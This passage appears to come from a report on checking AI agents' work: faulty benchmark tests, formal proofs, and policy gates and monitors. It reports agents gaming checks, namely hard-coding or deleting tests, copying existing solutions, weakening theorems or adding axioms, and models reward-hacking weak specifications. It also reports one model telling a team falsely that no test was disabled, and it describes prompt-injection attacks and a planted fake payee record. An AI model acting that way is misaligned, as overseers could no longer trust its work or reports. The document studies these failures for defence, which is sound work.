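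Epoch AI, a research group, found a similar shortfall outside programming. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks from the group's own work, such as graphic design and planning research, and the two best models averaged 65% on its marking scheme. One reason they give for models doing better on benchmarks than at useful work is that benchmarks are limited to tasks that are easy to grade. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in a later round, which included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, no model met the standard Epoch sets for employees, not even the two that lead its index of benchmark results.

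### Tests that reject correct work

A test can also be stricter than the task and reject correct work. Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, checked the scripts of OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark in which agents operate a desktop computer and hand-written scripts check the results. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 55.9% of 361 tasks. The researchers reviewed every pass and found no false accepts. Two annotators then examined the roughly 159 failures. One judged 37 to be successes and the other 35, and they agreed on 34. Counting those 34 as successes, the scripts rejected about 14% of the agent's correct runs, and its true success rate was about 65%.

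The causes were ordinary. One task was to set the Chrome browser's language to Korean, and the agent used typed commands instead of the menus. Another was to rename a photo file after the mountain it showed. The agent chose "Mount Huashan.jpg", but the script accepted only names such as "Mount Hua.jpg" and "Huashan Mountain.jpg". A third task was to add a column to a table with columns A and B. The agent put it in column D, but the script checked only column C.

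Loosening such a script can let wrong answers through. A script that accepted any file name containing "Hua" would pass "Mount Huashan.jpg", but also "Huangshan.jpg", which names a different mountain. A faulty script can also make an AI checker seem less accurate than it is. The checker that Cui and colleagues were developing agreed with the scripts on 83.1% of runs and with the human verdicts on 92.9%.

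Estimates of how often SWE-bench Verified's tests reject correct solutions differ widely. METR's maintainers reviewed changes that had failed the tests on 27 problems and found a valid change for only one of those problems. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that at least 59.4% of the problems OpenAI audited had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI audited problems that models often failed, which are more likely to have faulty tests, so its figure is a poor estimate for the whole benchmark. METR's sample is so small that the true rate could be almost one in five.

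OpenAI then recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. Some tests enforce details that the instructions never mention, and others check so little that an incomplete solution passes. Experienced engineers named weak tests as the most common fault in 9.4% of the tasks, while OpenAI's AI-assisted review found them in 4.1%. OpenAI says much of the trouble arises because developers wrote the tests to confirm one particular change, while the benchmark uses them to judge every possible solution.

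### When the agent can reach its tests

An agent that can read the three billing tests can pass them by writing a function that returns the three expected answers and zero for any other input. If it can also edit the tests, it can delete the ones that fail. Both approaches follow an instruction to make the tests pass, so the agent need not intend to cheat.

Other people can weaken the tests too. In a scenario from *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), a simulated colleague adds a file that she describes as diagnostics needing no review. The file removes a failing test that had exposed a real bug from the run, and the suite then reports 12 passes. The log that the model read showed one failure before the colleague's change and none after it. Without opening the file, the model told the team that no test had been disabled and that it planned to merge the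 code. A short program could have caught the missing test by comparing the list of tests that ran with the list from the day before.

Agents can also find an existing solution instead of working one out. In its August 2025 study, METR hid the tests from the agent, but in several runs the agent found the human author's solution on GitHub, and METR excluded those runs. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories. These incidents show that agents sometimes do this, but not how often.

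The defences take little work. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a set-up that cuts off the network and deletes every record of changes made after the problem was reported. A company can keep a copy of its tests where the agent can't edit them, and run that copy before accepting a change. Hiding some of the tests prevents the agent from storing their answers, but then the agent can't use them to find its own mistakes.

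Agents often write new tests along with their changes, but a test that would have passed before the change is no evidence that the change worked. FrontierCode therefore runs the agent's tests on the original, faulty code and requires them to fail. Many tests in everyday use would not meet this requirement. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) studied coding agents' changes meant to make software faster, and found that in most of the accepted changes, the added tests also passed on the old code. Tests that check only the output should pass on both versions, because a faster program should give the same output as a slower one, so a test has to measure speed to detect the improvement.

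A wrong repair can still turn a failing test into a passing one. For example, if a test checks that no bill exceeds the price of the more expensive plan, an agent could pass it by capping bills at that price without fixing the cause of the overcharge.

### Reading back what changed

Developers can run a function on a thousand inputs, but many of an agent's steps, such as editing a spreadsheet or making a payment, happen once. A program can check these steps with a read-back check, in which it reads the changed state independently of the agent and compares it with the request. In the billing task, it would fetch the list of payments from the bank instead of trusting the agent's statement that it had paid.

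Reading the trace is often not enough to check an agent's work. Cui and colleagues point out that the decisive evidence about a desktop task may be in a file or setting that no screenshot shows, so even people struggle to judge the task from screenshots. They let their checker open files and run commands. Because such a checker could alter what it inspects, they recommend limiting its permissions and giving it read-only access on real systems.

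Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, measured read-back checks in an AI business analyst made by Dastidar's company, Leni. The system edits spreadsheets with a software library that writes formulas but doesn't calculate them, so the model that writes a formula never sees its result. After each edit, the spreadsheet program LibreOffice recalculates the file, separate code reads the values back, and a small model trained for this task compares them with the request. If it finds a discrepancy, the model that made the edit tries to fix it.

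The check ran on 397 tasks from a public benchmark, and 40 of the resulting spreadsheets were wrong. It caught 8 of these, of which the system repaired 6, and passed the other 32, a false-accept rate of 80%. It flagged none of the 357 correct spreadsheets. The whole system scored 11 percentage points higher than the model alone, but only 1.5 of those points came from the read-back loop. Most of the rest came from better instructions and the software around the model. Recalculation shows what a formula produces, but an error is caught only if the result is then recognised as wrong. Dastidar has not yet sorted the 32 misses by cause.

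Small gains in the reliability of each step can add up over a long task. If ten steps each succeed 95% of the time, independently, all ten succeed about 60% of the time. A check that catches a fifth of the errors, three quarters of which the agent then repairs, would raise this to about 65%. If the check caught every error and the repair rate stayed the same, the success rate would be 88%. Dastidar derives a formula for this effect, but writes that the data do not yet test it.

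When the model that had written the spreadsheet did the comparison itself, the number of rescued tasks fell from six to two. Dastidar takes this as a sign that the checker's independence matters. The evidence is thin, because each figure comes from a single run, and two full runs of the unchanged system differed on 11 tasks, mostly because of a server failure. The small model was also specially trained to check such work, which could explain some or all of the drop. Dastidar has not tested an independent model without that training, which would separate the two explanations.

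## Can mathematical proof replace inspection?

Formal verification is a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program meets its specification in every case the specification covers, whereas a test tries only one input. For the billing function, the specification would be the contract's formula, with the length of the month as a variable. The agent's version always divides by 30, so any attempt to prove that it meets this specification would fail, even if nobody thought to test July. Researchers also apply such proofs to agents' plans and tool calls, but most of the evidence concerns code.

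### How the proof of a program works

The program below adds the whole numbers from 0 to n. It is written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and is adapted from an example in *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026).

```
method SumTo(n: int) returns (total: int)
  requires n >= 0
  ensures total == n * (n + 1) / 2
{
  total := 0;
  var k := 0;
  while k < n
    invariant 0 <= k <= n && total == k * (k + 1) / 2
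  {
    k := k + 1;
    total := total + k;
  }
}
```

The line that starts with "requires" is the precondition, which must hold before the program runs. The "ensures" line is the postcondition, which the program must guarantee when it finishes. The invariant must hold before the loop starts and after every round. From these lines and the code, Dafny derives the statements it has to prove, known as proof obligations:

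1. The invariant holds at the start. Both k and the total are 0, and 0 ≤ n by the precondition.
2. Each round preserves it. If the total is k(k + 1)/2 and the program adds k + 1, the new total is (k + 1)(k + 2)/2, which is the same formula for the new k.
3. When the loop ends, the postcondition holds. At that point k is no longer less than n, and the invariant keeps it from exceeding n, so k = n and the total is n(n + 1)/2.
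4. The loop does end, because n − k falls by one each round and can't drop below zero.

These four arguments cover every n from 0 upwards without anyone running the program. If an agent swaps the two lines inside the loop, the program leaves out the last number, and the second obligation fails. After one round, k is 1 and the total is still 0, but the invariant requires a total of 1. Dafny reports which obligation failed and where, and an agent can use the message to repair the code. Dafny can also reject correct code. Without the invariant, it would reject the correct version of this program because it couldn't prove the third obligation.

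Dafny sends its proof obligations to a solver, a program that tries to prove or disprove logical and arithmetical statements automatically. Verus does the same for Rust programs. In proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq), a person or an AI model supplies the proof, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. This takes more work, but it allows proofs that a solver can't find by itself.

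### Why nobody has to read the proof

The kernel checks only whether each step follows from the rules of logic, so it doesn't matter who wrote the proof or how many failed attempts came before it. A wrong proof can pass only if the kernel has a bug. Slides from Lean (2026) list several independently written kernels. A disagreement between two of them can expose a bug that would go unnoticed with only one.

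The largest recent example is a proof about xv6, the core of a small Unix-like operating system that students use. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, report that they used Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code to verify its 6,657 lines of code in 102 days, and found 11 bugs. The proof has about 1.6 million lines, which would take a person more than four years to read at a thousand lines a day. Kaashoek and Zeldovich don't inspect it, because Rocq checks it.

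The proof has about 240 lines for every line of code. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, puts the usual ratio in published projects at 3 to 10. Such projects used to need years of expert work. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), the verified C compiler CompCert took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq.

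A person still needs to read the theorem, which is the statement that the proof establishes. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes a 67-line program that sorts the numbers in even positions of a list upwards and those in odd positions downwards. Its proof file has 336 lines, but the theorem states only that the program finishes without an error and that the output list is as long as the input list. A program that returned the list unsorted would satisfy it too. A reviewer can learn this in a minute by reading the theorem, but may never notice it by checking only the other lines.

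An agent can also cheat by changing what it has to prove. In *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification*, Yao, Holzer and colleagues (2026) saw general coding agents get past hard problems by weakening the theorem or by adding an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Software from Ganguly and colleagues blocks both tricks. It freezes the theorem so that an agent can edit only the proof. A separate program then rechecks the finished file and rejects any axiom not on an approved list, even if the agent reports success.

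### Success rates and costs

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, gave language models formal specifications and asked them to write both the program and its proof, a task they call vericoding. In September 2025 the models succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. The three sets of tasks overlapped only partly, so the languages account for only some of the difference.

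The newest results mostly concern a narrower task, in which the model receives both the program and the specification and only has to find the proof. In October 2026, Ganguly and colleagues, most of them at Amazon Web Services, reported on a system that runs Anthropic's Fable 5 model. It settled all 189 tasks in the VERINA benchmark, whose creators had reported a best result of 4.9% in 2025. It also settled 597 of 600 tasks in NTP4VC, which come from existing C and Why3 programs. In nine of those, it proved the statement false, which reveals a fault in the program or the specification.

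Ganguly and colleagues then built a harder test by automatically translating Rust programs into Lean. These programs contain details that textbook examples leave out, such as whole numbers with a maximum size. With half an hour per statement, the same system proved 52.7% of 2,000 sampled statements. It did best on edge cases (84.1%) and worst on explicit contracts (31.0%). Some of the statements it did not prove may be false, since AI wrote them too.

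Proving that a single function is correct has become cheap. Yao and colleagues proved all 189 VERINA tasks for about $80 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash (roughly $0.42 per task) and about $245 with GPT-5.6-Terra (roughly $1.30 per task). Larger programs remain difficult. With its best model, their system solved 26 of 43 tasks from whole code repositories, while general coding agents solved at most 3. *ProofCoder* (2026), a system for Rocq, raised the success rate on program proofs from 47% to 60% at about half the previous cost. None of these costs includes writing the specification.

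Much of the success depends on letting the model try again after each error message. *Can Open-Weight LLMs Produce Kernel-Verified Coq Proofs?* (2026) tested six freely downloadable models on theorems from real projects, allowing one attempt per theorem, and the best model proved 12%. Many failures were syntax errors or answers that broke off before the end. Breen and colleagues tested repeated attempts on 250 competition problems in which the model also writes the program. GPT-5.5 solved 11.6% in a single attempt, while their system solved 56.4% with up to 20 attempts.

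Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes complete proofs for two algorithms in the cryptographic library behind Windows and Azure. They are SHA-3, which computes digital fingerprints of data, and ML-KEM, which sets up secret keys and is meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers. Preview builds of Windows already run the verified code. Agents write much of the proof, but Microsoft doesn't give a success rate or a cost.

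Individuals have also completed large projects. Hickey (2026) reports in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* that one researcher with consumer AI subscriptions went from application code to a processor design in five weeks, and that no person reviewed any of the proofs. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) used Claude Code to verify more than thirty published algorithms. These projects show what a determined expert can do, but not how often similar attempts fail.

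### A correct proof of a wrong program

Suppose a user asks for a program that returns the largest number in a list. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, use this task to show how a proof can succeed while the program is wrong. In Dafny, their example amounts to this:

```
predicate MaxCorrect(nums: seq<int>, result: int)
{
  result >= 0
}

method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (result: int)
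  ensures MaxCorrect(nums, result)
{
  result := 0;
}
```

MaxCorrect is named as a test for the maximum, but it only requires that the result is not negative. Dafny verifies the program by proving that 0 ≥ 0, even though the program returns 0 instead of 7 for the list [5, 3, 7]. The specification also rules out correct programs, because the largest number in [−4, −2] is −2.

A proper specification for a program that finds the largest number in a list has the precondition that the list is not empty. It also requires that the result is in the list and that no number in the list exceeds it. A program that met only the first of these two requirements could return 3 for [5, 3, 7], and one that met only the second could return 1,000. The precondition can also be wrong. If it required a list of exactly one number, a program that always returned the first number would pass.

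Vempaty and colleagues distinguish three levels of "verified": whether the verifier accepts the program, whether the proof refers to a stated specification, and whether that specification captures what the user wanted. They measured the first two on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, with ten attempts at each. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the programs in a pipeline copied from earlier research, with Dafny as an intermediate step to Python. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs. Only 5.3% of the accepted programs had any postcondition, and 1.9% had one that referred to a condition in the separate specification file.

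Much of this comes from the pipeline's instructions, whose sample program has no postcondition, only a list of expected outputs. Dafny assumes these outputs are right during verification and checks them when the program runs. So for most of the programs, Dafny had proved properties such as that the program finishes, but not that its answers are right.

Vempaty and colleagues warn that a proof can be meaningful without referring to the specification file. A programmer can write a meaningful postcondition directly into the program, for example that the result is twice the input, and it will fail their check because it doesn't refer to anything in the file. A postcondition that does refer to a condition in the file will pass, even if that condition is always true. Most of the programs were not wrong, since 92.6% of all attempts passed HumanEval's basic tests. But a reader can learn very little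 from the 99.1% figure about what Dafny proved.

The study's own pipeline, used for the third level, accepts a program only if its postcondition refers to the specification file. On one set of Rust problems, 124 of 1,080 fully proved programs (11.5%) failed hidden tests. On another, 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) failed. These failures could come from weak specifications like the one for the maximum, errors in the translation from Dafny to Rust, or errors in the tests. The study doesn't separate these causes.

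A further check compared each specification's preconditions with reference versions and tested its postconditions on correct and incorrect outputs. Of the 1,316 programs that had a proof and passed the hidden tests, only 535 (41%) also passed this check. A weak specification does no harm while the program is correct, but if an agent later introduces an error, the proof may still succeed.

### Specifications that leave out part of the task

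Users rarely supply a formal specification, so an agent would usually have to write one from an ordinary request. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the 500 software problems in SWE-bench Verified. Without help, Claude Opus 4.8 passed the hidden tests on 85.0% of the problems. When it also had to write a specification and prove its code against it, its pass rate was 83.8% to 85.6%, depending on the verification tool. When the researchers supplied a correct specification, prepared with access to the accepted solution, the rate rose to about 95%.

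Some of that gain came from telling the model which functions needed changing, which alone raised the rate to 88.2%. A specification in structured English did as well as a formal one on this measure, at 97.8%. The model seems to have benefited mainly from being told exactly what the maintainers wanted, and less from proving that it had done it.

AI auditors accepted only 56% of the specifications that the model wrote by itself. The most common fault, in 42.5% of cases, was covering too little of the task. In the billing example, an agent might specify and prove the function that calculates a bill but leave out the one that calculates refunds. Customers could then receive the wrong refund even though the proof was correct.

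Stanford's *VeriBench* found the same weakness when agents had to turn Python programs into Lean programs with theorems about them. Files from OpenAI's Codex and Claude Code always compiled, but their theorems covered only about 10% of what the human-checked reference theorems covered. An AI judge made that estimate, so it is rough. Many of the theorems also had no proof. Lean still compiles a file when "sorry" is written in place of a proof.

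A theorem can also leave the same kind of gap as the derangement specification, which a function could satisfy by rejecting every candidate. One VeriBench program must refuse to copy data that doesn't fit into a fixed space. Its safety theorem would hold even for a program that refuses everything, so someone has to add another theorem stating that the program copies any data that fits.

Training can teach a model to exploit such gaps. Tan trained models on Dafny tasks and rewarded them whenever the verifier accepted the result. The reward rate rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but inspection showed that the models were exploiting weak specifications instead of writing the intended programs. After Tan removed the weak tasks and changed the training method, the success rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%.

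A specification can also be correct but omit a practical requirement. Breen and colleagues ran 127 of their proved programs, all for easy and medium competition problems, against the original tests. Only 38 passed. The other 89 gave no wrong answers but ran out of time or memory. The specifications set no limits on either, and the automatic translation into Python slowed the programs further.

### What the proof takes for granted

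In April 2026, the blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reported an attack on lean-zip, a file compression program that ten AI agents had written and proved in Lean. One of its main theorems guarantees that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than one gigabyte returns the original. On its own, this theorem would also hold for a program that never compressed anything. It also covers only files that lean-zip itself has compressed, whereas an attacker would send a file made for the attack.

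The blogger removed the theorems and documentation, so that nothing would reveal that the code was verified, and told a Claude agent to look for faults. The agent used fuzzing, which runs a program on many automatically varied inputs and checks for crashes and memory errors. It completed 105,823,818 runs in about 19 hours. It found no memory errors in the proved code, but found two faults elsewhere.

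One bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every Lean program relies on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24 bytes. If a file's stated size is 2^64 − 1 bytes, the sum is too large for a 64-bit number and wraps round to 23. The runtime then reserves only 23 bytes, and the program may write far more than that. Every version of Lean up to that point had this bug, and a fix was pending when the post appeared.

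The other fault was in lean-zip's archive header parser, about which nobody had proved anything. The parser accepted whatever size the header gave, requested more memory than the computer had, and crashed. A 156-byte file was enough to trigger either fault.

Finding no memory errors in the proved code is encouraging, but Lean's design prevents many such errors even in programs without theorems. This kind of fuzzing is also a weak test of the compression theorem, because it can easily miss wrong output that causes no crash. The experiment is more informative about the limits of what the proof covers, where both faults lay.

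Every proof relies on unproved assumptions like these, though a project can choose which ones. Kaashoek and Zeldovich proved their theorem about the finished machine code of xv6, so they don't need to trust the compiler that produced it. They still have to trust Rocq and a mathematical model of the computer. For the processor, they used the model from RISC-V International, which maintains the standard, and they found and corrected a bug in it. They wrote their own model of the memory and devices.

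Their theorem guarantees that if a user types "echo hello world" and no error occurs, the system can print only "hello world". A system that printed nothing would also satisfy the theorem, so they ran xv6 to confirm that it responds. The theorem also doesn't rule out one program reading another's data without permission.

Verified repairs to existing software rest on even more assumptions. Ma and colleagues prove only the new or changed code, and they use axioms to describe the older functions it calls. The proof also covers a version of the repair written in the verifier's language, not the Python that the project runs. They use random inputs and AI auditors to check that the axioms match the older functions and that the two versions of the repair match each other, which gives evidence but not proof. Cedar, Amazon's language for rules about who may access what, has a similar gap. According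 to Tan, Amazon rigorously tests Cedar's production code against a Lean specification.

### What people still have to do

Reading code is an unreliable check. Heartbleed, a bug in the widely used security library OpenSSL, survived two years of code review, as *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) points out. For any property that someone can state precisely, a proof is a better check than reading the code. But a person still has to choose the property, read its formal version, and know what the proof assumes.

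Cryptography is well suited to proof because a public standard specifies most of what the code should do. Microsoft's engineers keep the Lean specification close to the wording of the standard so that a reviewer can compare the two line by line. They also run the specification on the official test data. Agents help draft the specification, but people review both it and the main theorems. For each verified function, a web page lists the preconditions, guarantees and remaining assumptions, so a developer who can't read Lean can still notice if a guarantee is too weak.

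A manager's instruction to correct a billing error comes with no specification. A proof could establish that the refund formula is correct for every customer on the list, but the manager has to decide whether former customers belong on it. Even when experts agree on what they mean, stating it formally can be slow. Tan mentions a mathematics project in which a team took a month to express a single theorem in Lean. For xv6, Kaashoek and Zeldovich were heavily involved in designing the specifications, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper.

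Programs can make the reading easier by testing the specification. They can check whether the postcondition rejects a wrong answer, such as 0 for the list [5, 3, 7]. Ma and colleagues also require the proof to fail for the original, faulty code and for most versions of the correct code that contain one small deliberate error. A specification that passes such tests can still omit part of the task, because the errors used in the tests come only from functions that somebody thought to include.

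Once people have agreed on a specification, they don't have to reread everything after each change. *A Verified Implementation of the L*-Algorithm in Lean (2026)* describes how Claude Code reorganised parts of a verified program and added new theorems. Lean guaranteed that no change broke a property already proved, so the reviewers had only to check that the theorems expressed what they intended. A team could let an agent revise code and proofs on its own, but have it call a person before changing a theorem, a precondition or the list of axioms. The team would still need tests or a reader for anything the specification leaves out, such as speed or maintainability.

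## Can rules, sandboxes and undo make inspection unnecessary?

A policy gate is ordinary software between an agent and its tools that allows or blocks each call by fixed rules. It can stop a forbidden payment without anyone reading the trace. Sandboxes, limits and backups reduce the damage from a wrong step, even if no one recognises the mistake. None of these controls confirms that a permitted step was right. They can replace inspection only where a rule captures what matters, or where a mistake is easy to reverse and someone will notice it in time.

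### One call through a policy gate

Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to move a flight to Friday, and the airline's policy says that basic economy flights can't be modified. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, describe a gate that would handle the request like this:

1. The agent looks up the reservation, and the gate records from the tool's reply that the ticket is basic economy.
2. The agent proposes a call to the tool that changes flights.
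3. The gate finds the rules attached to that tool. One of them forbids the call while the cabin is basic economy.
4. The recorded fact matches the rule, so the gate blocks the call and returns an error that quotes the policy. The agent can then offer the customer something else.

The gate decides in about three microseconds, without a language model. It takes its facts only from real tool results and the user's own messages, never from what the agent writes. A planted instruction may cause the agent to treat a transfer as approved by the customer, but it doesn't change the gate's records. A customer's confirmation covers only one attempt, so the agent has to ask again before retrying a failed change.

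The wording of a rule determines what happens when a fact is missing. A rule that requires a confirmation blocks the call if the gate has no record of one, but a ban lets the call through if the gate lacks the fact that would trigger it. For example, the ban on changing basic economy flights wouldn't stop an agent that had skipped the lookup.

Even this simple rule was too broad. The airline's policy lets basic economy customers upgrade their cabin if they keep their flights. But the same tool changes both flights and cabins, so the gate blocks these upgrades too.

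### From a written policy to working rules

A language model produces the rules by reading the policy and proposing conditions from a fixed list that a person prepared. It does this five times, and the system keeps only the rules that appear in most of the attempts. Ordinary code also checks whether each proposed rule can work at all, and it repaired or rejected 37% of the proposals for the airline and 13% for a retailer.

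One faulty proposal came from the instruction to authenticate customers before doing anything else. It blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools that authenticate customers, so no conversation could have started. Another required the customer's approval to look up a flight's status. When Yu and colleagues switched the checks off in a separate test, 8 of the 14 resulting airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could not work.

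A rule can run as written and still enforce the wrong policy. In a trial with a telephone company's policy, the instruction to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment became a rule that banned requesting payment while a bill is overdue. The researchers found the error by replaying old conversations against the rule, which would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in conversations that the agent had handled successfully.

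The table shows how the finished gates affected an agent running gemma-4-26B, a fairly small open model. The airline and retail rows come from τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations, and show the share of the agent's changes that broke the policy. The other rows come from AgentDojo and show the share of planted attacks that succeeded. In those rows, the success columns cover runs without an attack.

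| Setting | Violations or successful attacks, no gate | With gate | Task success, no gate | With gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 66.3% | 2.6% | 39.2% | 47.6% |
| Retail | 30.8% | 6.9% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Banking | 46.5% | 0.0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 3.6% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Office work | 7.3% | 0.0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |
| Slack messaging | 70.5% | 0.0% | 90.5% | 14.3% |

Yu and colleagues counted policy violations with a separate set of hand-written rules, which is fairer than using the rules the gate enforces. But the hand-written rules cover only 16 airline clauses and 11 retail clauses. Of the 40 violations left in retail, 21 broke two clauses that the system had never turned into rules. On the airline tasks, the agent made 116 changes with the gate and 353 without it. It still completed at least as many tasks with the gate, because two thirds of the changes it made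 without the gate were violations. Airline success rose from 39.2% to 47.6% and retail success fell slightly, but both differences are within the margin of error.

The losses in the lower rows occur because the gates also block legitimate details that the agent finds by reading. The banking gate allows payments only to accounts that the user has named or that appear in the transaction history. This stops an attacker who plants an account number in a document, but it also stops the agent from paying a legitimate bill if the account number appears only on the bill, as it usually does on a first invoice from a new supplier. On Slack, most legitimate tasks involve people, channels or links that the agent discovers by reading, so the gate blocks most of them.

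Some payments were wrong even where the table shows zero. In 8 of 288 attacked banking runs, the agent responded to the planted instruction by paying someone already in the transaction history. The attacker got nothing and the gate detected no violation, but the user hadn't asked for the payment. In the travel runs, four of the five successful attacks only required the agent to say something, which a gate on tool calls can't prevent.

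Some gates let a language model supply facts that a program can't work out. In *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a model may judge whether an argument came from an untrusted source, and fixed rules then decide on the call. A solver checks those rules for gaps before anyone uses them, but it can't check whether the model classified a particular email correctly.

### Proving a plan before the first call

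A gate that checks one call at a time can stop an agent halfway through a task, for example by blocking a replacement booking after the agent has cancelled the old one. To avoid this, *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) has the agent write out its whole plan, including the branches. The verifier Dafny then tries to prove that the plan complies with the policy before the agent calls any tool.

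In one example, an agent is asked to cancel a reservation. The policy allows this only within 24 hours of booking, and only after the agent has checked that the customer hasn't flown any of the flights. The agent's first plan is to look up the reservation, calculate how many hours have passed since booking, and cancel if the result is 24 or less. Otherwise, it will decline.

The verifier tracks what is guaranteed to be true at each point in the plan. At the cancellation step, the booking is guaranteed to be at most 24 hours old, but no earlier step has checked whether the customer has flown, so the proof fails. The agent gets a message that identifies the missing check and can revise the plan up to eight times. A plan passes if every call gets valid inputs, the agent can't get stuck, and every path complies with the policy.

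A plan can also require later steps, such as reading a file back after writing to it. A gate that checks only the next call can't ensure that the agent takes them.

A monitor also checks each call against the policy, because the agent may depart from its plan and some plans never fully pass the verifier. If the monitor blocks a call, the agent can look in the plan for another way to finish the task.

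He and colleagues tested the system on 207 tasks with four models and recorded no violations, while the best of the other safeguards had no violations in 93% of tasks. With the system, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 88.0% of airline tasks without a violation, compared with 52.0% without safeguards. The figures were 90.4% and 46.5% for retail tasks, and 18.6% and 11.6% for a set of long file and terminal tasks. Without safeguards, the agent completed 30.2% of those long tasks if completions with violations are included, so enforcing the rules prevented it from finishing some of them.

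Planning raised the cost of an airline task from $0.32 to $0.80, because the agent makes a new plan at each turn of the conversation. It lowered the cost of the long tasks, which needed only one plan, from $0.97 to $0.43.

The figure of zero violations is less impressive because the monitor enforces the same specifications that define a violation. He and colleagues also corrected some of these specifications and added missing ones while they audited the results. In a test with GPT-5.4-mini on 50 airline tasks, the agent still committed 12 violations when it had verified plans but no monitor, and none when the monitor was added. So the guarantee against violations comes from checking each call, and the plan mainly helps the agent finish the task.

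### Rules about the whole trace

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) divides rules into four kinds, based on the information a monitor needs to check them. The first kind concerns a single call, such as a ban on payments above €5,000. The second relates a call to earlier data, such as a rule allowing payments only to accounts the company has dealt with before. The third concerns timing, such as a rule that an agent may export a customer's data only within 24 hours of the customer's consent. The fourth depends on the meaning of text, such as a rule against promising compensation that the company doesn't owe. A program can check the first three kinds if the trace contains the necessary facts, but a person or an AI judge has to read the text to check the fourth.

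They write their rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. One of them reads

□ ∀a (destructive(a) → ⧫ approved(a))

The square means "at every point in the trace", ∀a means "for every action a", the arrow means "if … then", and the diamond means "at some point up to now". So whenever the agent takes a destructive action, such as a deletion, an approval of that action must already be in the trace.

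One recorded run consists of a database search, a read, a confirmation of the deletion and the deletion itself. The monitor raises no alarm because the confirmation comes before the deletion. Without the confirmation, it would raise an alarm at the deletion. However, the version the researchers ran on these records accepted any earlier approval in the same run, so permission to delete one file would also have covered another.

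The study used five generic rules of this form, which require approval before an agent destroys something, switches off a protection, makes a payment, sends data out, or operates or configures a device. It replayed recorded AgentDojo runs by GPT-4o through an existing monitoring program and didn't run any agents itself. The rules caught 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%) and fired on 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%). In banking, they caught 97.4% of successful attacks but also fired on 79.2% of harmless runs.

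At those overall rates, most alarms would be false. If one run in a thousand contained a successful attack, then in 100,000 runs the rules would catch about 70 of the 100 attacks and raise about 29,300 false alarms. A reviewer would have to look at about 420 alarms for each attack found.

Much of this comes from information missing from the records. In AgentDojo, the user sends one message at the start and cannot approve anything afterwards, and none of the 68 tools records an approval. A rule against payments without approval therefore flags every payment, whether it is legitimate or a theft. None of the three attack benchmarks in the study records when events happened, so the researchers could test timing rules only on logs they had written themselves.

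Approvals are common where the user can reply. In τ-bench, an earlier benchmark of customer-service conversations, the user gives explicit permission before the agent changes anything in 52.5% of 1,980 recorded runs. Those runs contain no labelled attacks, so they can't be used to measure how accurate the rules would be with approvals in the trace. The 29.3% is therefore a poor forecast for a company that logs approvals properly.

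Using more of the history made the rules more precise. The generic payment rule alone caught 79.2% of successful banking attacks and fired on 44.0% of harmless runs. Restricting it to payees that had never appeared in the account's earlier data lowered those rates to 70.0% and 24.0%.

But attackers could exploit the narrower rule. A single planted line, formatted like an account record, made the attacker look like a known payee in 94% of the runs that the rule would otherwise have flagged. Kekatos and colleagues fixed this by accepting a payee only if it appeared in the reply to a lookup that the agent had actually made. The planted line then never worked, and the rule caught as many attacks as before. The fix wouldn't help if an attacker controlled the system that answers the lookup.

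A rule that checks the history of events will block legitimate work if approvals are missing from that history, and outsiders can get past the rule if they can add to the history. A company that wants to rely on such rules has to decide in advance which events its software will record and who can write them.

### Making mistakes easier to reverse

A company can't always reverse a bank transfer, but it can arrange to catch mistakes before a step takes effect or while the loss is still small. The billing agent in the earlier example could use several common methods to do this when it corrects the code, refunds 412 customers and emails them.

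| Method | In the billing task | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox, an isolated copy in which the agent works | The agent corrects the billing program and runs it on copied data | Making the copy takes time, and it may differ from the live system |
| Dry run | The payment program lists the refunds without paying them | Something has to check the list, and the data may change before the real run |
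| Staged release | The agent refunds 20 customers first | The rest wait, and the first 20 have no protection |
| Spending limit | The agent can refund at most €5,000 a day | Correct refunds wait too, and losses below the limit still happen |
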